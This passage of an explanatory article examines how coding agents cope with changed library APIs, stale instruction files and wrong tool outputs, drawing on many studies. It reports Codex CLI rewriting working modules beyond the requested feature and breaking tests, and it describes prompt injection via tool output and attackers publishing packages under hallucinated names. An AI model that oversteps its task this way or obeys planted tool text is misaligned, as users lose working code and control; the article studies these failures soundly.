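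Modified functions were the hardest. Even when the models had the documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that adopted the update ran. Removed functions were easier to replace, probably because the models often knew the replacement already. A modified function keeps its name, and the models often kept using its old parameters. The documentation made one model, CodeLlama-13B, much worse at modified functions. Among its programs that adopted the update, the share that ran fell from 41.9% to 14.3%.

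One reasoning prompt asked the model to analyse the documentation before writing code. A second asked it to check its finished program for the old function, missing parameters, invented arguments and invalid syntax, and to rewrite the program if it found a problem. With both prompts, about 74% of the programs that adopted the change ran, up from about 66% (a relative increase of 11.33%). Most of the gain came from the second prompt. Of all the programs, 67% now both adopted the change and ran.

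Outdated memory does not account for all of the remaining third. In this best condition, 195 programs ignored the change and 781 adopted it but failed to run. GPT-5 mini classified 47.9% of those 781 failures as unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. That leaves about 600 programs, a fifth of the total, that failed for reasons connected with the update.

The models were also old and mostly small. The strongest, GPT-4o mini, adopted the change in 98.61% of cases when it had the documentation. Current models probably do better, but we can't tell from the study by how much. The models also couldn't run their own code. An agent can, and running the code is a better way to find the many errors that stop a program than having the model reread its work.

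### When the agent already has a plan

In Ashik and colleagues' study, the prompt asked for the updated function. In practice, an agent usually comes across the documentation partway through a task, after deciding what to do. Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) reports a small test of this situation.

The task was to upgrade a SharePoint Framework project. The agent's default plan was to change the version numbers in `package.json`, the file that lists a project's dependencies. This isn't enough, because an upgrade also changes, adds and removes other files. Going from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.2 takes three successive upgrades, and each page of release notes covers only one of them. A separate command-line tool works out the whole sequence, and the documentation recommended it in a tip that included the exact command.

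The agent ignored the tip. After the writers made it more direct, the agent used the tool in one of five runs. They then added a warning that editing `package.json` alone would cause build failures, and the agent used the tool in all five.

If the wording made no difference, a split this uneven between two sets of five runs would occur about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the writers had already tried and rejected another wording. They also tested only one task with one unnamed agent. The warning listed the kinds of files that need to change, which may have helped. Microsoft's explanation is that an agent can treat a tip as optional but has to drop a plan when it reads that the plan will fail. This is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate that effect.

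Still, documentation writers can easily try the advice. They can run the agent without the page to see what it does by default. If the default fails, they can state on the page that it fails and how, and put the correct command immediately after. Microsoft recommends saving such warnings for defaults that actually fail, so that agents don't learn to skip them. An effective warning can also become outdated. If a later release makes the old method work, the warning will keep steering agents away from that method until someone deletes the warning.

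*Behind SPFx Dev Skills* (Mastykarz, 2026) describes a similar way to decide what guidance to write for agents. Microsoft used evaluation data to find what agents didn't know about SPFx and focused its guidance there, which avoids using tokens on what models already know.

### When agents open documentation

The wording of documentation can only help if the agent opens the page. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, from August 2026, examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 interactions with documentation. Agents initiated 70.2% of these, and 7.5% followed a failure such as a tool error. Most of the rest followed a user's instruction. These figures include writing documentation. For reading and searching alone, agents initiated 62.5% of interactions, and 9.7% followed a failure.

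The study assigned these causes from the four events before each interaction, so "self-initiated" doesn't mean that the agent had recognised a gap in its knowledge. More than half of the reading and searching involved the agents' own working notes or instruction files, which can themselves be stale. Only 2.3% involved API references. The study covered only files in the repository and would have missed manuals that agents read online, so this figure doesn't show that agents neglect library manuals.

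After a failed test, build or tool call, the agent's first step was to read documentation in 5.4% of cases, to read code in 31.0% and to simply retry in 19.9%. An outdated call that still runs doesn't produce a failure at all. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore tie documentation lookups to an event the agent can see, for example by requiring a version check before it writes new code against a library or upgrades one.

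### Checking the version that is installed

A version check has four steps, in this order:

1. **Read the installed version.** A lockfile records the exact versions that the package manager chose, whereas a dependency list may give only a range. If the environment might have changed since someone wrote the lockfile, query the package manager or the interpreter that runs the program.
2. **Open the documentation for that version.** The release notes between the version the agent remembers and the installed one are often the quickest way to find what changed.
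3. **Inspect the installed function's signature or source.** This catches mistakes in the manual and local modifications.
4. **Run a minimal call.** Choose an input for which the old and new behavior would differ.

In the timeout case, the first two steps should be enough to find the right default.

A change to NumPy shows what the later steps add. NumPy 2.0.0, released in June 2024, introduced `numpy.unique_values`, which returns the distinct values in an array. The older `numpy.unique` does nearly the same thing and appears in far more code. Suppose an agent has to count the distinct readings in sensor data that uses NaN ("not a number") for missing readings. The agent remembers `numpy.unique`, but the newest manual also lists `numpy.unique_values`.

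The agent first runs `python -c "import numpy; print(numpy.__version__, numpy.__file__)"` with the interpreter that will run the script. The second value shows which copy of NumPy the interpreter loaded. If the version is 1.26.4, `numpy.unique_values` doesn't exist, and code based on the newest manual would crash. If the version is 2.0.0, the agent opens the 2.0 manual, which describes `unique_values` as an alternative to `numpy.unique(x, equal_nan=False)`. Running `help(numpy.unique_values)` then shows that the function takes only an array, so passing an option from `numpy.unique`, such as `return_counts`, would cause an error.

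For the minimal call, the agent passes an array containing 1, NaN and NaN to both functions, where each NaN represents a missing reading. `numpy.unique` merges the two NaNs and returns two values, while `numpy.unique_values` keeps them separate and returns three. An array of ordinary numbers would not have revealed the difference. Which count the user wants depends on the task. In most cases the user probably wants neither, and the agent should remove the missing readings before counting.

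GPT-4o mini got this function wrong in the test by Ashik and colleagues. Despite having the documentation and both reasoning prompts, it called `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` only as a variable name. The result happened to be correct because the array held only whole numbers.

The agent should check the version again after installing anything, because the package manager may install a different version than expected. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) describes an agent that used `npx`, which downloads and runs a JavaScript package, without specifying a version. Recent releases of SharePoint Framework's generator accept only certain versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and the test machine had a different one. npm, the package manager behind `npx`, therefore installed the newest release without such a restriction,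 version 1.11.0 from July 2020, instead of the latest, 1.23.0. The agent had the correct latest version number, but it carried on because the command had succeeded.

Version numbers are also a poor guide to whether an upgrade needs checking. By convention, a change in the first number means existing code may break and a change in the last number means a harmless fix, but maintainers don't always follow this. In November 2026, Microsoft reported giving agents the same breaking upgrade labeled as either 2.0.0 or 1.4.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the upgrade in all ten runs when it was labeled 2.0.0, but in only two when it was labeled 1.4.3, and it often left the app broken. LibEvoBench avoids the problem by recording changes to each function, regardless of version number.

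An agent doesn't need to go through all four steps for every call. If the release notes show no change to a function since well before the model's cutoff, memory is probably good enough for routine use. If the function changed recently, the agent should go through all four steps, ideally before building anything on it. An agent that discovers after twenty edits that a library has replaced its login method will have to redo those edits.

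### Models that reject the current date

A model can also reject correct, current information. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model rejected the date and accused him of trickery. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date only once it could look up current information.

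The same mistake can affect ordinary coding and editing work. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a developer wanted help with a script whose data included dates in 2025. In its reasoning, the model described the dates as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's machine. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer editing a nonfiction newsletter found that Gemini 3's reasoning treated the text as fiction set in 2025. These are anecdotes about older models from one company, so they don't show how common the problem is now.

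The model's reasoning in these cases was poor even without a clock. People use a model only after its training data end, and often for a year or more after its release. If the data end in 2024, 2025 is an ordinary date to see. The system clock could be wrong, but an agent can check it against the date of the latest commit in the repository or the time reported by an outside server. If they agree, the agent should accept the date and stop treating recent files as errors.

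The names of newer AI models could cause similar trouble. An agent's training data doesn't include models released after its cutoff, so the agent might mistake a new model's name in a configuration file for a typo and replace it with an older model's name. Before changing the name, the agent should query the provider's list of available models. Similarly, the SharePoint agent that doubted the new command-line tool could have resolved its doubt by checking whether the command was installed.

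### Invented package names

Models also make the opposite mistake and accept names that don't exist. In Ashik and colleagues' best condition, 63% of the programs that failed to adopt a newly added function called an invented one instead. An invented function usually just causes an error, but an invented package is more dangerous because anyone can publish a real package under that name.

Public registries such as PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, let almost anyone publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note the package names they repeatedly invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. When an agent later invents the same name and looks it up, the registry returns a real entry. That entry proves only that somebody registered the name, not that the agent's memory was correct. Installing the package can run the attacker's code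 before the agent imports anything. `npx` is even riskier, because it downloads and runs the package in one command.

The agent needs evidence that connects the package name to the project it means to use. The best source is the project's own website or repository, which should give the exact install command. The agent should find that site without relying on the link in the package's registry entry, because an attacker can link to any site, including the real project's. A package already in the user's lockfile is safer than a new one because someone has chosen it before, though that may have been an earlier agent. A recent first release, very few downloads or a name close to that of a popular package should make the agent suspicious. But an established history doesn't prove that a package is safe, because attackers sometimes take over existing packages.

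If a package name is missing from the public registry, the agent may have invented it, or the package may be in a company's private registry. The agent should check the project's registry settings to find out. It should not try similar names until one installs, because an attacker may have registered one of them. If it still can't connect the name to a known project, it should leave the package uninstalled and ask the user.

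## Settling conflicts between documentation and code

In a user's own project, the instruction file and the code can disagree about something as basic as how to report progress. No newer manual exists to settle the disagreement, so the agent has to work out which one is wrong. Most of the evidence concerns instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, where one outdated line can affect every session.

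### How often instruction files go stale

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for stale references in the instruction files of 356 public repositories. They reused the checker that Tan, Wagner and Treude had built for README files, and counted a name as stale if it was in the source code when the instruction file first appeared but is no longer there. The checker flagged at least one stale name in 82 repositories, or 23.0%.

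The 23.0% figure is rough. One author inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged only 32 to be genuine. Many of the others were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The method also misses names that someone added to the file later, and any outdated line that names no code element, such as a style rule the team has dropped. Treude and Baltes treat the figure as a sign that the check is feasible rather than as a measure of how common the problem is. The checker flagged only 1.3% of the 18,048 names it could verify, so an agent that distrusted instruction files in general would usually be wrong.

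Busy projects also have outdated instructions for agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of Supabase, a database platform that moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library. For 13 days afterwards, a file for agents still described the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to avoid React 19 patterns. In the repository of Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, an AGENTS.md file had an instruction for 24 days to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

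### Agents follow the file and report the conflict

In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested what agents do with such a file. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as `print` or `logging` for status messages. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file always prescribed the other. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's general tendency to use `logging` would not favor either source.

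Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every project twice in two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the researchers told the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. They added this instruction as a sentence in the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects.

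Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. The rest matched neither.

| Agent | Choices matching the code | Runs that reported a conflict | Runs that rewrote existing code | Runs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.5% | 79 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Claude Code with the sentence | 94.4% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex CLI | 0.8% | 2 of 80 | 20 | 63 of 80 |
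| Codex CLI with the sentence | 88.3% | 80 of 80 | 0 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code detected the conflict in nearly every run and followed CLAUDE.md anyway, so better detection would not have changed what it wrote. One of its replies treated the existing code as the error, listing four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md".

Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, where the user had asked only for a new feature, the agent replaced `Column`, a fixed set of named values, with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

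With the sentence, 91.4% of all choices matched the code and neither agent rewrote anything, which is a large effect for a single sentence. This is an improvement only if the code is right, as Xu and Wu assumed when they designed every project. From their description, an agent had no way to determine whether the file was outdated or stated a new policy that the code had yet to adopt. Following the file was therefore a defensible guess, but rewriting working modules because of that guess was much harder to defend.

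### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu explain the behavior by how each source reaches the model:

1. A developer records how the code looks in the form of a command, such as "Use print() for progress messages". When the code changes, the line becomes false, but it still reads as a command.
2. The harness puts the instruction file into a user message ahead of the task. Claude Code introduces it with a demand that the model follow the instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI wraps it in a tag that labels it as instructions.
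3. The agent opens a module, and the code arrives as a tool return.
4. Training has taught the model an instruction hierarchy, in which system and user messages take priority over text from tools. The stale line therefore ranks above the code that contradicts it.

The added sentence works within this ranking. Both harnesses put the user's personal file in the same message as the project's file, so the sentence ranks equally with the stale line. It also specifically addresses disagreements between documentation and code.

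The hierarchy exists to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in text that a tool returns, such as a web page, an email, a log or someone else's code. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool, and reports that this training makes them more resistant to such attacks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in it "as information rather than instructions to follow". In one example, a web page tells visiting language models to add a certain link to their answers, and the model should leave it out. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update to the spec but mention no change to this rule.

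The spec allows users to delegate authority, sometimes implicitly. A user who asks a coding assistant for a feature presumably wants it to respect the project's AGENTS.md, README and relevant code comments, even if it reads them through a tool. How much the assistant should trust a file depends on where the file came from. It should trust an AGENTS.md in the working directory more than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and it should not trust a random web page at all.

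None of this requires an agent to follow a line that it can see is out of date. The hierarchy ranks instructions, and a module that calls `logging` isn't giving one. It is information, and the spec tells models to use tool output as information. The spec also tells them to set aside an instruction that they suspect is mistaken, and to ask before a costly action if the user may have made an error. If Xu and Wu are right about the cause, the models have learned a broader rule than the one OpenAI wrote down, and they discount evidence from tools as well as commands. (OpenAI's spec doesn't govern Claude, but Claude Code behaved in much the same way.)

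Their evidence for that cause is only suggestive. They correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the sentence would reverse the result. But a model that obeys the most explicit instruction, whatever its source, would behave the same way.

An earlier experiment points towards that simpler explanation. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put a standard in STYLE.md and had the existing code do the opposite. Harnesses don't normally load a file of that name, so the agents probably read it with a tool, as they did the code. They still followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials. The tasks appear to have included an instruction to read the standard, which could count as delegating authority to it, so the result doesn't refute Xu and Wu. A cleaner test would deliver the same text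 once as an instruction and once as a tool result, without mentioning it in the task.

### What a wrong standard costs

In some of those trials, Mohammadi and colleagues used a standard that prescribed the worse practice and code that followed the better one. The agents then stored money as floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors, and used timestamps with no time zone. A capable model would be unlikely to do both unprompted, so the standard must have caused these choices.

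They also compared three conditions, with ten trials in each and 3,385 scored decisions in total:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code showing the better way | 33% |
| A standard that prescribed the worse way | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it. The comparison supports that, but the middle row also shows the risk of relying on code alone. Every example in the repository showed the better practice, but the agents copied it only a third of the time. Correcting the standard would have improved the results far more than deleting it.

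### Three real stale lines

Conventions are a hard case because code can run whether it follows the documented convention or the one used in the codebase, whereas an agent can discover that a path in an instruction file no longer exists by trying it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three lines with outdated paths from active open-source projects in November 2026. Each line had been correct until the maintainers moved some code, and each had stayed in its file through every later edit. In 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed.

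| Stale line | Runs that used the old path: line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow: command for running some tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub: steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog: location of a piece of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used a stale line when the task led them to it. Every bug fix in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python code, ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the documented command. In aghub, 39 of 40 runs went to the old folder when the bug report described the problem vaguely, compared with 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the tasks in cog needed the file that the stale line located, so the result there doesn't show that outdated locations are harmless.

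The pyflow case shows how an outdated command can mislead an agent without an obvious failure. The project's AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. In July 2026, the maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` but didn't update the command. Mehtiyev and colleagues introduced a bug by reversing a condition, and Sonnet found and fixed it with a search, a read and an edit. It then ran the documented command to check the fix, piping the output through `tail` to see only the last few lines.

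The old folder was gone, so pytest ran no tests and exited with an error. But a shell normally reports the exit status of the last command in a pipe. The last command here was `tail`, which succeeded, so Claude Code recorded the call as a success. The printed output showed that no tests had run, and the agent needed two more attempts to verify its fix. Verification took one call with the corrected command.

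In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and the harness marked none of those calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. Haiku often made this worse by discarding error messages.

The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, so a benchmark that counted only fixed bugs would not have shown any of this. On the pyflow tasks, Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis and was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Mehtiyev and colleagues found no clear difference in effort for Haiku, whose runs varied widely, or for either model on the other two lines. Two extra calls matter little in one task, but they can recur in every later session that runs the stale command.

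The line would also stay wrong, because no agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In the 133 runs that used an old path, agents mentioned the mismatch in the final reply 21 times and never proposed correcting the file. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but the agents should have mentioned the mismatch because a maintainer rarely reads the log of a successful run. Xu and Wu's sentence is an instruction to make this kind of report, and their agents followed it in all 160 runs that included it. It might work equally well for stale paths, though neither group tested that.

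Simple changes to the harness could also help. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, flagging any nonexistent path in an instruction file, treating "no tests ran" as a failure, and setting the shell's `pipefail` option, which makes a pipeline fail if any command in it fails.

Correcting the line worked better than deleting it, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment. When the pyflow file gave no test command, Sonnet made as many calls as when it gave an outdated one, because it first had to find a way to run the tests. Without the aghub line, agents still went to the old folder in a quarter of the runs because they guessed it from the layout of the code.

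### Whether correct instruction files help

If instruction files did little good even when correct, the simplest way to deal with outdated ones would be to have fewer files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which was not statistically significant, and raised the cost of running the model by up to 19%. Files the agents generated themselves had no significant effect on success and raised costs by 20% to 23%.

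The agents did follow the files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the repository, which explains much of the extra cost. Repository overviews, which agent vendors recommend, did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favorable result. Across 124 pull requests (proposed code changes), an agent had a lower median running time and produced less output when the project's AGENTS.md was present. The different measures could explain part of the disagreement, because a file adds input on every call and can raise the total cost even if the model writes less. They don't explain all of it, since Gloaguen and colleagues also saw more steps and more reasoning. *Do Context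 Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also points out that work reporting efficiency gains did not control for how the file reached the model.

Success on bug fixes also measures only part of an instruction file's value. A rule against logging personal data would not raise the pass rate, but a team might care about it more than anything else in the file. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the agent could not get from the rest of the repository. That would also leave fewer lines that could become outdated.

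### When the document should take priority

Many of the lines worth keeping in documentation should override the code. An agent that always trusted the code over the documentation would be wrong in at least four common situations.

**The code has a bug.** In half of Mohammadi and colleagues' design, the standard specified integer cents, but the existing code divided money as floating-point numbers. The agents followed the standard and wrote better code than the repository contained. Had they followed the sentence from Xu and Wu, they would have copied the bug. Xu and Wu's scoring hides this problem. One of their 16 choices was how to store money, and they tested each choice in both directions. If one of the two conventions was worse, "matching the code" meant copying it in about half of those projects.

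**Other programs have to follow the specification too.** Suppose a file format requires times in UTC, but a project's three existing exporters all write local time. If a fourth exporter copied them, it would match the rest of the project but give the wrong times to everyone who reads its files. The three exporters' agreement is weak evidence that local time is correct, because a developer may have copied one from another.

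When code contradicts a security rule in the documentation, the agent should follow the rule. Suppose CLAUDE.md forbids writing customers' email addresses to the log, but six modules do it anyway. The agent should not log addresses in its new code, and it should report the six modules, whose violations may be the reason someone wrote the rule. If agents followed the existing code instead, anyone whose code gets into the repository, including the developers of a bundled third-party library, could influence how agents handle sensitive data.

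**The team is partway through a migration.** A team decides to replace `print` with `logging`, records the decision in CLAUDE.md and converts 3 of its 40 modules. The file now describes a convention that most of the code doesn't follow yet. An agent that copied the unconverted modules would use `print` in new code, which the team would then have to convert.

In its current state, that last project looks much like one with a stale file, but the agent can use the project's history to tell them apart. `git blame` shows when each line of a file last changed. If the line about logging is newer than most of the code and the latest modules follow it, the migration is probably still going on. If the latest modules don't follow it, the line is probably stale. The agent should check the date of the line rather than the file, because a recent edit to the file is weak evidence that the line is current.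 The maintainers of cog edited their instruction file 13 times after the code moved and left the stale line in place each time.

### Behavior that nobody promised

Code can also behave consistently in ways its developers never promised to preserve. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. This is known as Hyrum's law, and its implications for an agent depend on whether the agent is using the interface or maintaining it.

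An agent that uses an interface should rely only on behavior that the documentation guarantees. In version 3.6 of standard Python, dictionaries kept their entries in the order in which they were added, but the release notes warned programmers not to depend on it. A probe would have shown the same order every time without revealing that it wasn't guaranteed. Python's developers later guaranteed the order in version 3.7. The developers of the Go programming language instead deliberately made the order of a loop over the equivalent structure vary, so that nobody could come to depend on it.

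An agent that maintains an interface has to be careful about changing code to match its documentation. Suppose a function is documented to return an empty list when there are no reports, but it has always returned `None`, and a dozen other modules check for `None`. Changing the function would break all of them. The agent should leave the function alone and report the mismatch, so that the maintainers can either correct the documentation or plan the change. Codex CLI made this kind of mistake when it replaced `Column`, which the tests, among other things, depended on.

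### Separating descriptions from rules

Xu and Wu suggest a distinction between descriptions and rules that resolves most of these cases. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it against the code, while "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule that an agent should follow even if nobody else has.

To tell whether a line of documentation is a description or a rule, an agent can imagine that every module in the project departs from it. The line is a description if it would then be out of date, and a rule if the modules would be at fault. "Use print() for progress messages" is probably a description, and the ban on logging email addresses is certainly a rule. Grammar doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because developers write both as commands.

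Some lines contain both a rule and a description. The pyflow command contains a rule (check your work with these tests) and a description (they are in `tests/ifds`). When the folder was missing, the agents rightly dropped the description and kept the rule.

The distinction also shows where Xu and Wu's sentence is likely to fail. Their results apply directly to the first row below, and the other rows are predictions.

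| Disagreement | What the sentence would probably produce | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The file prescribes `print`, but the team has moved to `logging` | `logging` | The same |
| The file names a test folder that has moved | Tests run from the new folder, and a report of the old path | The same |
| Callers rely on `None`, but the documentation promises an empty list | `None` stays, with a report | The same |
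| The file prescribes integer cents, but the code uses floating-point numbers | More floating-point money | Follow the file and report the code |
| The file bans email addresses in logs, but six modules log them | A seventh module that logs them | Follow the file and report the modules |
| The file prescribes `logging`, but the team has converted only 3 of 40 modules | Another module that uses `print` | Follow the file |

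Asking the agent to report the conflict limits the damage in the last three rows, because the user at least learns of it. This helps less when the agent works unattended and its code goes live before anyone reads the reply.

Xu and Wu also propose that vendors put the precedence rule in the system prompt, so that every user benefits. This seems unwise while the rule makes no exception for requirements, because in the system prompt it would outrank every project's instruction file, including any security rules there. A user who adds the rule to a personal file, by contrast, has chosen it and can remove it.

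A more careful instruction would have four parts:

- Where the file describes the code, such as its names, paths, commands or style, and the code differs, follow the code.
- Where the file sets a requirement for correctness, security or the handling of data, follow the file in new code.
- In both cases, report the disagreement, and leave existing code alone unless the task is to change it.
- If it isn't clear whether a line is a description or a requirement, look at its history. If that doesn't settle it and a mistake would be hard to undo, ask.

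This version is untested and, unlike the single sentence, it depends on the agent classifying lines correctly. Developers can make classification easier by giving a reason with each rule. For example, "Use `logging`, because the monitoring service cannot read printed output" is clearly a requirement, and an agent can also check whether the reason still holds.

Developers can drop most descriptions, since an agent can get the same information from the code. Commands are an exception. Sonnet made about two fewer calls per task with a correct test command than with no command. A project's automated checks can also run each documented command after every change and fail if the command finds no tests.

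## Deciding whether to believe a tool's answer

Tool returns can be wrong, so when one contradicts what the model recalls, the agent has to decide which to believe.

### Four cases

Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, a benchmark released in August, distinguish four cases by whether the recalled answer and the tool return are right:

| Recalled answer | Tool return | Best response | Always trusting the tool | Always trusting memory |
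|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the shared answer | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the recalled answer | Fails | Succeeds |
| Wrong | Right | Follow the tool | Succeeds | Fails |
| Wrong | Wrong | Report the conflict and abstain | Fails | Fails |

No fixed preference succeeds in all four cases. Always abstaining doesn't help either, because it is the best response only when both sources are wrong. The agent also can't tell which case it is in. If it recalls a timeout of 30 seconds and a probe returns 10, it sees the same two numbers whichever one is right.

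To measure how models decide whether to believe a tool's answer, Varlamov and colleagues collected 542 factual questions with verified answers and prepared a plausible wrong answer for each. Each model first had to give its best guess without tools. It then received the same question with a tool result that the researchers had made either right or wrong.

The four instruction-tuned models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly repeated whatever the tool returned. When their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they gave the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0% of cases, so models whose own answer was wrong followed a wrong tool almost as often as a right one.

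These are small models from 2024, but a single test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. The model kept a correct answer 21% of the time and followed a correct tool 96% of the time. Because the models had to guess, some of the correct answers they gave up were probably guesses they had little reason to keep.

Research on such conflicts began with text placed directly in a model's prompt. Longpre and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping the names in a passage. ClashEval (2024) measured how often models gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong passage, and how this varied with the size of the error and the model's confidence.

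Cheng and colleagues studied tools instead of passages and looked for conflicts that arise without tampering. They asked models the same questions twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions, made up of 7.2% where the tool-based answer was right, 2.7% where the answer from memory was right, and 4.2% where neither was. When Qwen-2.5 72B's two answers differed, the one from memory was right more often (11.6% of all questions, against 8.3% for the tool-based answer). A tool-based answer can also be wrong because the model misused a working tool.

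When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to settle the conflicts, it showed no clear preference. It chose a wrong tool answer over a correct memory 41.7% of the time and made the opposite mistake 41.9% of the time. Two 8B models almost never preferred a wrong tool answer, unlike the models of similar size in MemToC. The format may explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues showed the model both answers and asked it to choose. Their paper describes the two error measures inconsistently, so the figures are rough.

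### How often agents adopt a wrong return

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, a study from September, tested 14 models with three tools. They took a normal return from each tool and changed only the part that affected the answer:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Two stranger versions gave "11", the answer to a different question, and "Teslan Fengrave", an invented name.
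- **Sub-agent.** The agents summarized papers and novels by requesting five-sentence summaries from a second agent. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one, or added a false claim. In one summary, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running Python. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed the sign in half the problems. A harsher version used factors of up to 101.

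The adoption rate is the share of cases with false content in which the agent used that content in its final answer, counting only cases where the agent received it. The override rate is the adoption rate on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages for the plausible search errors, the replaced claims and the smaller numerical errors.

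| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better evidence of a mistake. An agent has no useful memory of last week's news, so adopting a false search result about it is reasonable. Doing so is harder to justify on a question such as which animal first orbited the Earth. All 14 models had the correct answer, Laika, in memory, yet several answered Albert II when given altered search results. The override rate for search was still 53.9% on questions whose answers never change.

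The agents accepted absurd errors less often, but still too often. They adopted an unrelated value such as "11" in 12.6% of cases, an invented or wildly implausible value in 36.9%, and a number wrong by a factor of more than two in 24.5%.

Agents adopted the code executor's wrong numbers least often when the error was easiest to see. They adopted 14.7% of wrong numbers with a reversed sign and 56.3% of those with the correct sign. The rate was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms. It also differed greatly between models. The rate was 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B and 8.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, even though GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool.

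Larger frontier models also adopted wrong search results. Yang and colleagues gave four of them 90 of the search questions, with one run per question. Adoption ranged from 48.9% for Grok 4.6 to 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, and override from 33.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 was in between on both. The sample is too small to rank the models, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. Newer models may do better, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, since Gemini 3.7 Flash had lower rates on the full set of questions than any of these four.

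Errors also combine when a task needs several tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They solved more than 98% of the tasks when the tools gave correct answers, but only 20% to 26% when both answers were wrong.

When a sub-agent reported on a long document, agents adopted its false claim in 94.7% of cases and overrode a correct answer in 91.9%. These are the highest rates in the study, but trusting the report was sensible because the agents couldn't read the document. Without the report, they answered 40.3% of these four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so many of the overridden answers were probably lucky guesses.

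### Whether deference is a mistake

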